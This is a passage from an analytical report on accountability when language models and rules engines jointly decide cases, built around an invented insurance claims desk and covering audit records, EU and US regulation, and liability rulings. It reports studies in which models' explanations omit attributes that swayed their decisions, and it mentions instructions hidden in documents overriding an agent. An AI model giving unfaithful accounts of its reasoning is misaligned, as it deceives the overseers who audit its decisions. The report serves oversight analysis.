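- Every generated node carries details of the model, the instructions, the retrieved sources and any human edits.

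If a graph fails a check, the program lists the faults, and the system retrieves new evidence, requests another draft or brings in a person. Only a graph that passes enters the official record. Moghaddam presents the design, an argument for its guarantees and worked examples, but reports no measurements from running it.

A claim with neither a link nor a label cannot get in, but none of the five checks establishes that the linked passage supports the claim. At the claims desk, "she notified us on the 21st" could link to her letter, an approved source, and pass whether or not the letter supports that date. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking claims to sources does not guarantee that the claims are correct.

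A validator can check a value's form, range and consistency with other values, and the 21st passes all three checks. The record will then show an approved source, the current rule and a correct subtraction, so an auditor who only checks that each step follows from the previous one will find nothing wrong. *Hybrid AI Patterns* lists "plausible but wrong" as the only kind of failure that nobody can detect from the reply alone.

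### The claims desk with quotations

Suppose the invented claimant's letter contains these sentences: "I rang you on the 12th to report the theft. I flew home on the 21st." The insurer now requires the model to return the date of notification and the exact words that support it. One rule checks that those words appear in the letter, and a second checks that the date appears in those words. If either check fails, a handler reads the letter.

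| Date returned | Words returned | Words in the letter? | Date in the words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | "I rang you on the 12th" | Yes | Yes | Correct date accepted |
| 21st | "I rang you on the 12th" | Yes | No | Handler reads the letter |
| 21st | "I rang you on the 21st" | No | Yes | Handler reads the letter |
| 21st | "I flew home on the 21st" | Yes | Yes | Wrong date accepted |

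The two rules reject any date that doesn't match its quotation and any quotation the model made up. They accept a genuine quotation about the wrong event, because neither rule compares the quotation's meaning with the question.

The insurer could reduce that risk by having the engine try every date in the letter that falls after the loss. If all of them lead to the same decision, choosing the wrong one does no harm. If the 12th leads to payment and the 21st to refusal, the software sends the claim to a handler and shows the sentences containing those dates. Handlers then spend their time on claims where a misreading would change the outcome. This check still misses dates that the software can't recognise, such as "the Tuesday after we landed".

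Another claimant might write, "I rang on the 12th but nobody answered, and I got through on the 21st." The model can quote this exactly, but the quotation doesn't settle whether an unanswered call counts as notice. If the policy doesn't settle it either, a person must decide and give reasons. Quotations also can't correct the claimant's memory. If she really rang on the 13th, only a source such as the insurer's telephone log could show it. Accurate quotations won't correct a deadline that somebody has typed wrongly into the engine either.

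### What the record must hold

If the claimant complains six months later, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened to her letter, which requires more than the original and the final refusal.

| Item to keep | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | Had the insurer tested the version that read this letter? |
| Full instructions | Did the insurer ask for the date of notification, or only for "the date"? |
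| Documents supplied | Did the model receive every page? |
| Settings | Had anyone changed how the model selects words or how much it reasons? |
| Raw output | Did the 21st come from the model or from later software? |
| Validator results and rule versions | Which checks ran, and what happened when one failed? |
| The reviewer's changes and time spent | Did the handler correct anything, and could she have read the letter? |

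Moghaddam requires a record of the model version, the version of the instructions, the retrieved sources and any human edits, but not of how long the reviewer spent. Without that time, the record can't distinguish a signature given after four seconds from one given after four minutes. Even so, the time shows only that the reviewer had the opportunity to check the letter, since she may have left it open while answering the telephone.

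The raw output matters because other software may alter it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes a comparison system, built for a hackathon, in which a function rewrote a model's verdicts before passing them to the rules. The function resolved some "unclear" verdicts and entered "yes" when it could not reach the model. A similar function at the claims desk would make a failed connection look like a confirmed date. The record should therefore distinguish a failed call from a badly formatted reply, an unclear answer and a question the rules could not settle.

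It should also show what each check changed. The St. Gallen researchers call a check "decorative" if the software stores its result but no rule uses it. With such a check, the insurer might correctly record that a quotation was missing from the letter and still send the refusal.

Their engine stores each model answer and can replay a run without calling the model again. At the claims desk, a replay would show how the stored answer, the 21st, led to the refusal. The model might give a different answer if called again, even with the same letter and settings, so an investigator also needs fresh runs to estimate how often the mistake recurs.

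Keeping all this can conflict with requests to delete personal data. Claimants' letters may contain medical details, and the St. Gallen engine includes a tool that deletes every stored answer containing a specified text. Once the insurer has used such a tool on a letter, nobody can replay that step from the stored answer.

### Why the model's explanation is not the record

If someone asks the model why it chose the 21st and puts its reply on file, that explanation may leave out what influenced the answer.

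Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and asked the models for a decision and their reasoning. If changing the attribute moved decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, they concluded that the attribute had influenced the model. They counted the influence as unstated if the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

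Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either explanation. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

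These effects are small, about 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring. About a third of the influences found across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. The models also cited many of the attributes the researchers tested. But an investigator who had only the two loan explanations would have found a sensible financial reason in each and no sign that religion mattered.

Earlier work found similar omissions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer, or reordering multiple-choice options, changed models' answers without changing the reasoning they gave. Models that write out intermediate steps may explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three such models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the study used only one kind of hint on one set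 of exam questions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend the usefulness of models' explanations. They reason that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then had five other models predict the answers to slightly different questions, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, their measure is

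$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that an explanation produces. If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30 per cent. The measured values ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some access to information about themselves that outside observers lack.

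Yet 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The two studies are compatible, because explanations can be informative on average and still omit what decided a particular case. If the insurer's model often explained that it took the last date in a letter, the insurer would have a good reason to test letters with several dates. But for a single complaint, nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it is misleading. Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

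*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) cites 1977 psychological research showing that people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. The insurer should therefore not rely on the handler's memory of why she signed, but anyone who questions her can check her answers against the log of her changes and time.

### When another company holds the evidence

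The insurer can keep the letter, the rules and the handler's changes because all three pass through its own systems. Other parts of the record may belong to a software supplier, a cloud company or the provider of the model. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis of accountability in the European Union, Piernot points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

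According to Piernot, companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or later processing that shaped a result. Different companies may control updates and configuration, and sometimes no single company does. Without version records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed outcome.

The insurer can narrow the gap before a dispute arises. It can store each complete request as it leaves its systems and each raw reply as it arrives. It can choose a supplier that returns an exact version identifier with each answer, and require it by contract to announce changes and keep its logs for as long as claimants can complain. If the supplier adds hidden instructions or filters, the contract has to cover those too. Running a model on its own machines would give the insurer more control, but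 it would also have to maintain the model.

Quotations also make the insurer less dependent on its provider. Anyone with the letter can see that "I flew home on the 21st" doesn't state when the claimant gave notice, and this is enough to correct her claim. The insurer still needs the provider's evidence to find out whether an update caused the mistake and how many other claims it affected.

### What the safeguards cost

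Checks that reject wrong answers also reject some correct ones. When the St. Gallen researchers used a small open model for extraction, their strict quotation rule rejected correct values, and accuracy was 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. The same could happen at the claims desk if the model silently corrected a spelling mistake while copying a claimant's handwritten sentence, because the copy would no longer match the original.

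Suppose the model misreads 100 of the 10,000 invented letters, and the two quotation rules stop 80 of those errors but also reject 3 per cent of the 9,900 correct readings. Handlers would then have to read 377 letters, which would take about 31 hours at five minutes each, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But 297 claimants would wait longer even though the model had read their letters correctly, and 20 wrong dates would still get through. If the rules rejected 10 per cent of correct readings, handlers would need about 89 hours.

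Adding checks can make the process safer but slower. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports a hackathon system for paying invoices in which either the model or fixed checks could block a payment. The team tested it on 500 synthetic invoices, including 300 that the system should not have paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, the fixed checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In a blind test before the team added further checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices.

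The researchers recommend this design only where wrongly stopping something does much less harm than wrongly letting it through. An insurer can't assume that refusing a claim is the safe choice, because the claimant bears the loss. If its checks give conflicting results, it should hold the claim for a handler, and it needs enough handlers to prevent a hold from becoming a refusal in practice.

The insurer also loses some of the flexibility it wanted from the model. A claimant might write that she reported her loss on the 21st because she had been unconscious in hospital until the 19th. The model can read that sentence, but if the form it fills in has a field for the date and none for the reason, the engine will never receive the reason. Sending undecided cases to a person won't help her, because the engine can compare the date with the deadline and will refuse the claim rather than leave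 it undecided. The insurer could add a field for anything in the letter that might excuse a late report, and have a handler read every claim where the model fills it in. But it would then depend on the model to identify the excuse, and checking the model's quotations wouldn't reveal an excuse it hadn't quoted.

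## How medicines and banking regulators draw the line

Quotation checks, human review and detailed records take up handlers' time and make some claimants wait, so the hypothetical insurer has to decide which uses of a model need them and whether to rule out some uses. European medicines regulators and American bank supervisors have both faced this choice. The Europeans started with whether a model always gives the same output for the same input, while the main American framework starts with the harm a system could do. Neither applies to travel insurance, but the claims desk is a useful test for both.

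### The European draft on medicines manufacturing

Medicine makers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to keep every batch safe and of the right quality. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body of inspection authorities, published *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI, for comment. It supplements Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general.

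The draft concerns critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model used in them must be static, so it can't keep learning from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning its output is repeatable. A trained model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject" could meet both conditions. Because of these conditions, the draft says manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications.

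Language models are still allowed in non-critical work, where qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. A manufacturer might let a model write the minutes of a planning meeting for someone to check, but not decide whether to release a batch. The technical conditions in the draft rules apply only to critical applications, so the rules also take account of an application's consequences.

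### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Clause 3.3 applies when a model contributes to a person's decision and the manufacturer has put less effort into testing the model. The manufacturer should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, it should also keep records of this process. Someone may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

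Bhandari, the compliance consultant, describes this in Pharmaceutical Online as a trade in which the manufacturer tests the model less but documents more about the person reviewing. He considers the documentation harder because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

At the invented claims desk, testing the model less and checking every output instead would be a poor trade. At five minutes a letter, testing on 300 letters instead of 3,000 would save 225 hours once. Checking every output against its letter would take 833 hours a month, which would use up the saving within six working days. A factory that uses a model to classify 20 incidents a month could easily save time overall.

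The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for review of every output, whatever the model's properties. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had reportedly used AI to create specifications and procedures. The letter stated that an authorised person from the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the letter does not specify how much review is enough. Without that guidance, staff who may be held responsible have little reason to review less, even when a tool is reliable.

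### At least as good as the process it replaces

Under clause 4.3 of the European draft, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well people do the job now. If handlers at the claims desk misread 4 per cent of dates, a model that misreads 1 per cent would meet that standard.

A model can lower the average error rate while raising it for some claimants. Suppose the handlers misread 4 per cent of dates for every group, or 400 a month. The model misreads only 100, but 40 of those are among the 400 claims from American travellers, whose error rate rises from 4 to 10 per cent. To address this, the draft has manufacturers divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant and lets them set different criteria for each. One of its examples is division by geographical site, and a comparison by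 site exposed the fault in the tool Bhandari reviewed.

Each subgroup also needs enough test data. A random sample of 300 letters would include about 12 from American travellers, far too few to distinguish an error rate of 4 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

### The consultation and the move towards risk

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says in *Good manufacturing practice* that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. EMA is now considering a risk-based approach, in which controls would depend on the risk of each use.

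EMA organised a two-day workshop to collect evidence for this. The programme scheduled an open session on 30 June 2026 for experts to present their views, and a closed session on 1 July for the drafting group to review them. EMA asked how reliably guardrails, the technical limits and checks around a model, can prevent or contain fabricated data and wrong recommendations. It also asked what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place, and what evidence would show that the guardrails work.

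EMA asked whether some critical decisions would remain too risky under any combination of guardrails and oversight. A risk-based approach could therefore still prohibit language models for some tasks, but each prohibition would need a reason tied to the task.

In February 2026 EMA said it expected a final document by the end of the year. Pharmaceutical Online still called the annex a draft in its 17 November newsletter, so the exclusion of language models may change.

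### What American bank supervisors left out in April 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In April 2026 it joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their 2011 guidance on how banks should test and control models. The OCC published the new guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's counterpart is SR 26-2.

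The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This excludes deterministic rule-based processes that don't apply such theories. The agencies also left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions such as making payments) because they consider both new and rapidly evolving. If a bank ran the invented claims desk, the guidance would cover neither its rules engine nor its language model.

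The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI before deciding on further measures. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit language models but says there is a risk in removing it without a replacement.

The OCC had earlier warned banks not to rely too heavily on the definition of a model. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* describes a 2021 handbook, since withdrawn, under which banks were to match their controls to a tool's risk and complexity, whether or not it counted as a model. For example, a bank may not consider an algorithm that groups similar customers to be a model, but the algorithm can do substantial harm if the bank uses it to rate customers' risk.

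### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, especially generative and agentic systems. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities. The term does not refer to machines that surpass human intelligence. The OCC used such technology to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text.

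The framework creates no new requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory finding, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk, not for a departure from the framework alone. Existing laws on lending, payments and consumer protection still apply.

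#### Why simple rules can be riskier

The OCC suggests classifying uses of AI by their potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Transfer of agency is how far a bank lets a system act in a person's place. In a speech reported in ABA Banking Journal (*Hsu*, 2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, described a similar progression in which banks first use AI to inform people's decisions, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that carries out decisions itself. He said the risks of weak controls increase steeply with each stage.

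In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorised to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Suppose the hypothetical insurer lets its engine pay approved claims automatically, but an employee forgets to enter the £50 that the policy deducts from each claim. If the engine pays 400 claims a day, the insurer loses £20,000 a day until someone notices. A language model that summarises letters for handlers may fail in less predictable ways, but no money moves until somebody acts on a summary.

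#### Four risk tiers

The framework includes an optional method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the system or relies on a supplier. Crowell & Moring reproduces the tiers with the OCC's examples, some of which appear here.

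| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions |
| 2. High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve; reversible | Internal summaries for credit memos |
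| 4. Low | No direct action; no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

Technical properties still matter in this scheme. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), explainability includes whether a bank can trace an output to reasons that meet its legal duties, such as the duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. But the tiers are only a guide. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to any tier.

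#### Human control, accountability and records

The framework describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, as well as a human in the loop. Crowell & Moring quotes the framework's warning against reducing human roles to "a nominal click". National Law Review reports that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop or change an action. Large numbers of approvals can weaken her review. If a handler signs about 95 letters a day, an examiner would have good reason to ask how many she can check.

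A bank generally remains accountable for its use of AI when it outsources development or hosting, even if its supplier's product relies on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract. The framework also covers who monitors each system and who is accountable for its use.

A bank needs records to show that a system stayed within its authority. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the suggestion that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". At the claims desk, "reads claimants' letters" would be too vague to test, but a tester could find violations of "returns the date of notification with a quotation, and leaves the field blank if the letter gives no date". Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

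The records should also let someone reconstruct significant actions, according to another analysis in National Law Review. They can also help with redress. Legal 500 reports that the framework suggests a bank may, after an error, identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independently verify the remedy. If the insurer discovered why the 12th had become the 21st, it would need its records to find other claimants with the same problem.

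### Whether a repeatable language model would qualify

Suppose a medicines manufacturer downloads a language model, freezes it and runs it on its own machines, using arithmetic that keeps server load from changing its output. The model would meet both technical conditions in the PIC/S draft. The manufacturer still could not use it for critical work, because the draft excludes language models by name. The draft would need either an exception or a further reason for the exclusion.

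Other clauses suggest possible reasons. Clause 3.1 requires a comprehensive description of the data the model will receive, including all common and rare variations, which is very hard to provide for free text, however repeatable the model is. Clause 8.1 requires a record of the features in the test data that contributed to a decision. An explanation written by the model would be a poor substitute because it may leave out what influenced the answer.

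Some of the draft's other requirements would be easier to meet. A frozen model on the manufacturer's own machines would not change without the manufacturer's knowledge, which would help with the rules on change control. The manufacturer may not know which texts the provider used for training, but it could test the model on documents written after the training ended, which the draft permits as a way of keeping test data independent.

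Other models also have inputs that are hard to describe, though. Nobody can test a camera-based model on every possible photograph of a tablet, and the draft accepts a representative sample. A camera fixed above one production line produces a narrower range of inputs than people writing whatever they like, but a language model that copies one field from a standard form may have more in common with the camera-based model than with the model at the claims desk.

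Repeatability doesn't make answers correct, but it is useful. An inspector can rerun the input that caused a failure and get the same failure, and a manufacturer can test for repeatability without predicting how much harm a mistake would do.

The draft also allows people's performance to vary, provided the manufacturer monitors it under clause 3.3. The drafters need to explain why monitoring is enough for a reviewer who is sometimes inconsistent but could not be enough for a model that is. The fact that only a person can be called to account does not explain this, because the draft allows deterministic models, which can't be called to account either.

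### Rating consequences before the failures are known

A bank can't list all the ways a language model might fail before it uses one, so a rating based on consequences may seem like guesswork. However, the bank can limit the worst case without knowing its cause if it controls what the system is able to do. Let a be the largest payment an agent can make, r the number of payments it can make per hour, and t the number of hours before someone stops it. The most it can wrongly pay out is

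$$L_{\max} = a \times r \times t$$

Suppose the invented insurer lets an agent pay up to 60 claims an hour, each for no more than £500, and a handler checks the payments every four hours. If she recognises a fault at the first check after it begins and stops the agent, it can have paid out at most £120,000 by mistake. Hourly checks would reduce this maximum to £30,000, whatever caused the fault.

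National Law Review lists rate limits, minimal permissions and kill switches among the framework's suggested controls. These reduce the worst-case harm, but separate software has to enforce them. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, the agent may fail to follow them, or an attacker may override them with instructions hidden in a document.

The calculation doesn't capture harm from people relying on a model's text. An internal summary for a credit memo is in Tier 3 because a person makes the decision, but if the summary omits an earlier default, that person may approve a loan they would otherwise have refused.

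The rating also depends on what the organisation counts as one system. The model at the claims desk only extracts a date, which looks like support for a decision. The engine then uses that date to pay or refuse the claim, which resembles the real-time credit decisions in Tier 1. A manager could get a lower rating by assessing the extraction separately. Rating the whole workflow by its effect on the claimant, and applying that rating to every step that can change the outcome, would be safer.

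Counting human oversight in the rating creates another problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that extended use of AI can erode the skills overseers need. If a handler's signature could move the refusal letters from Tier 2 to Tier 3, the insurer might relax its other controls because of a review that catches few errors.

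The insurer could instead rate the workflow as if nobody reviewed the letters, then give the handlers credit only for the errors that testing shows they catch. It could test them by planting errors in the drafts.

Broad risk categories can also hide important differences. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that regulators and markets in the early 2000s treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, from corporate debt to complex products built from mortgage securities. Two uses of AI in the same tier may also need different controls. For example, a tester can try every case on a small rules engine but only a sample on a language model. Technical properties therefore still matter after the insurer has rated the consequences.

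Ratings also go out of date. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority or access can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. If the insurer let its model send refusals without a handler's signature, the model would misread dates as often as before, but every wrong letter would reach a claimant.

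## Who is liable when a mixed workflow fails

When a claimant is wrongly refused, courts and legislators have looked to the deployer that used the system, the professional who signed its output and the provider that supplied it, because a claimant can't sue a model or a rules engine. Liability rules differ by jurisdiction, so the discussion below considers the hypothetical insurer under several laws, each of which would apply only if the insurer did business in that jurisdiction.

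### The organisation that uses the system

The best-known decision about a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it gave no reduction after the trip.

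Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website,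 and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

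The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two fares Moffatt paid, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also added a reduced fare of $380, charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11 to get $474.23, when the total is $464.23. Readers can find these errors because Rivers published his figures and reasoning under his own name.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it may not concern a language model, since Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. In a commentary, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools programmed in advance. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, since Rivers said it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

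The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It gave no evidence of the reduced fare either, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt had heard by telephone. A deployer with poor records could lose in the same way.

The invented claimant would have an easier case than Moffatt because she wouldn't need to prove carelessness or reliance. If she reported her loss in time and met the other conditions, the policy obliges the insurer to pay, however the 21st got into its records. She would need Moffatt's argument only if, for example, the insurer's chatbot had told her she had 60 days to report the loss and she had waited.

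#### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has ruled out an argument like Air Canada's by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it applies to both providers and deployers. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

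The section doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff still needs an existing ground for suing, such as negligence, and the defendant keeps its other defences. The defendant may present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. It may also argue that another person or company was partly at fault.

An insurer in California could therefore not argue that the model changed the 12th to the 21st by itself. It could argue that the misreading was unforeseeable, but this comes close to the barred defence, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The argument would be weak if the insurer had found in testing that the model misread one date in a hundred, because it would then have expected about 100 wrong dates a month, even without knowing whose dates would be wrong.

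The definition of artificial intelligence in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so a rules engine probably falls outside it. That exclusion would hardly help an insurer whose engine contained the wrong deadline, because an employee typed the deadline in.

### The professional who signs

Professionals can face personal consequences for what they sign. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered the conduct of lawyers in two English cases.

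In the first case, a trainee barrister drafted and signed a man's challenge to a council that had not given him temporary housing. She cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the real reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required councils to provide such housing, when the statute only allows them to. After the council's solicitor pointed out that the cases did not exist, the law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors".

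The judge who first dealt with the matter ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, and the judge said he could not determine whether she had. He didn't need to, because she was professionally responsible for the document: "she puts her name on it". The two judges later found that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met, but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her to her regulator.

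The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a bank. The client had done legal research using publicly available AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor relied on that research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the point they were cited for. One invented decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

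The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested telling an AI tool not to answer when it was unsure, but the judges doubted that this would materially reduce the risk.

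#### How many such cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of these cases. It held 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the professional duty in *Ayinde* would not have applied to them. In the United Kingdom alone, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

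The number of filings with invented material seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Charlotin's database mainly counts decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up. A mistake is included only if somebody noticed it and a judge wrote about it, so the database doesn't measure how often lawyers' AI-assisted work is wrong. An invented case is fairly easy to notice because nobody can find it, but it is harder to notice that a genuine case doesn't support the point it is cited for, for the same reason that a genuine quotation about the claimant's flight home could pass the insurer's checks.

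Penalties can be far larger than in *Ayinde*. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. American lawyers penalised this way have broken a long-standing rule that they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, whatever produced the text. Some courts also require lawyers to label AI-assisted work. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, expects those labels to become useless once AI is part of nearly all the software lawyers use.

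### What a signature certifies

Under the approach in *Ayinde*, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has checked the document, whoever or whatever wrote it. The claims handler's signature does not necessarily mean the same thing, and the judgment contains a better comparison.

A paralegal at the law centre had sent the reply about "cosmetic errors", and the documents first available suggested that she had written it. After the client waived confidentiality, internal emails and notes showed that the barrister had supplied the wording, the supervising solicitor had approved it, and the paralegal had repeatedly asked for copies of the missing cases. The High Court concluded that she was "not at fault in any way". It referred the solicitor to his regulator, partly because he had responded inadequately to a clear warning.

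The handler resembles the paralegal more than the barrister. Her manager decides how many letters she signs, and she does not belong to a profession that requires her to check each date. If the insurer blamed her for the wrong refusal, a log might show that the claimant's letter never appeared on her screen, or that she had 95 other letters that day. Without the log, her name on the refusal would be the main evidence.

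Besides addressing the people who sign, the judges told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers understand and follow their duties when using AI. They said that courts would ask in future cases whether these leaders had done so. At the claims desk, the equivalent person is the manager who gave five handlers 10,000 letters.

A claims handler can currently sign every letter because nobody has said what her signature confirms. An insurer could define this by printing a statement above the signature line, such as "I have compared the date of notification with the claimant's letter". If that check takes five minutes and she has 4.5 minutes per claim, she could not truthfully sign the statement for every letter.

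#### Deloitte Australia's refund

Deloitte Australia had to return part of its fee in a dispute over a similar gap between signing off a document and checking it. Australia's employment department had hired the firm in December 2024, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The firm delivered a signed-off report and a "Statement of Assurance", and the department published the report in July 2025.

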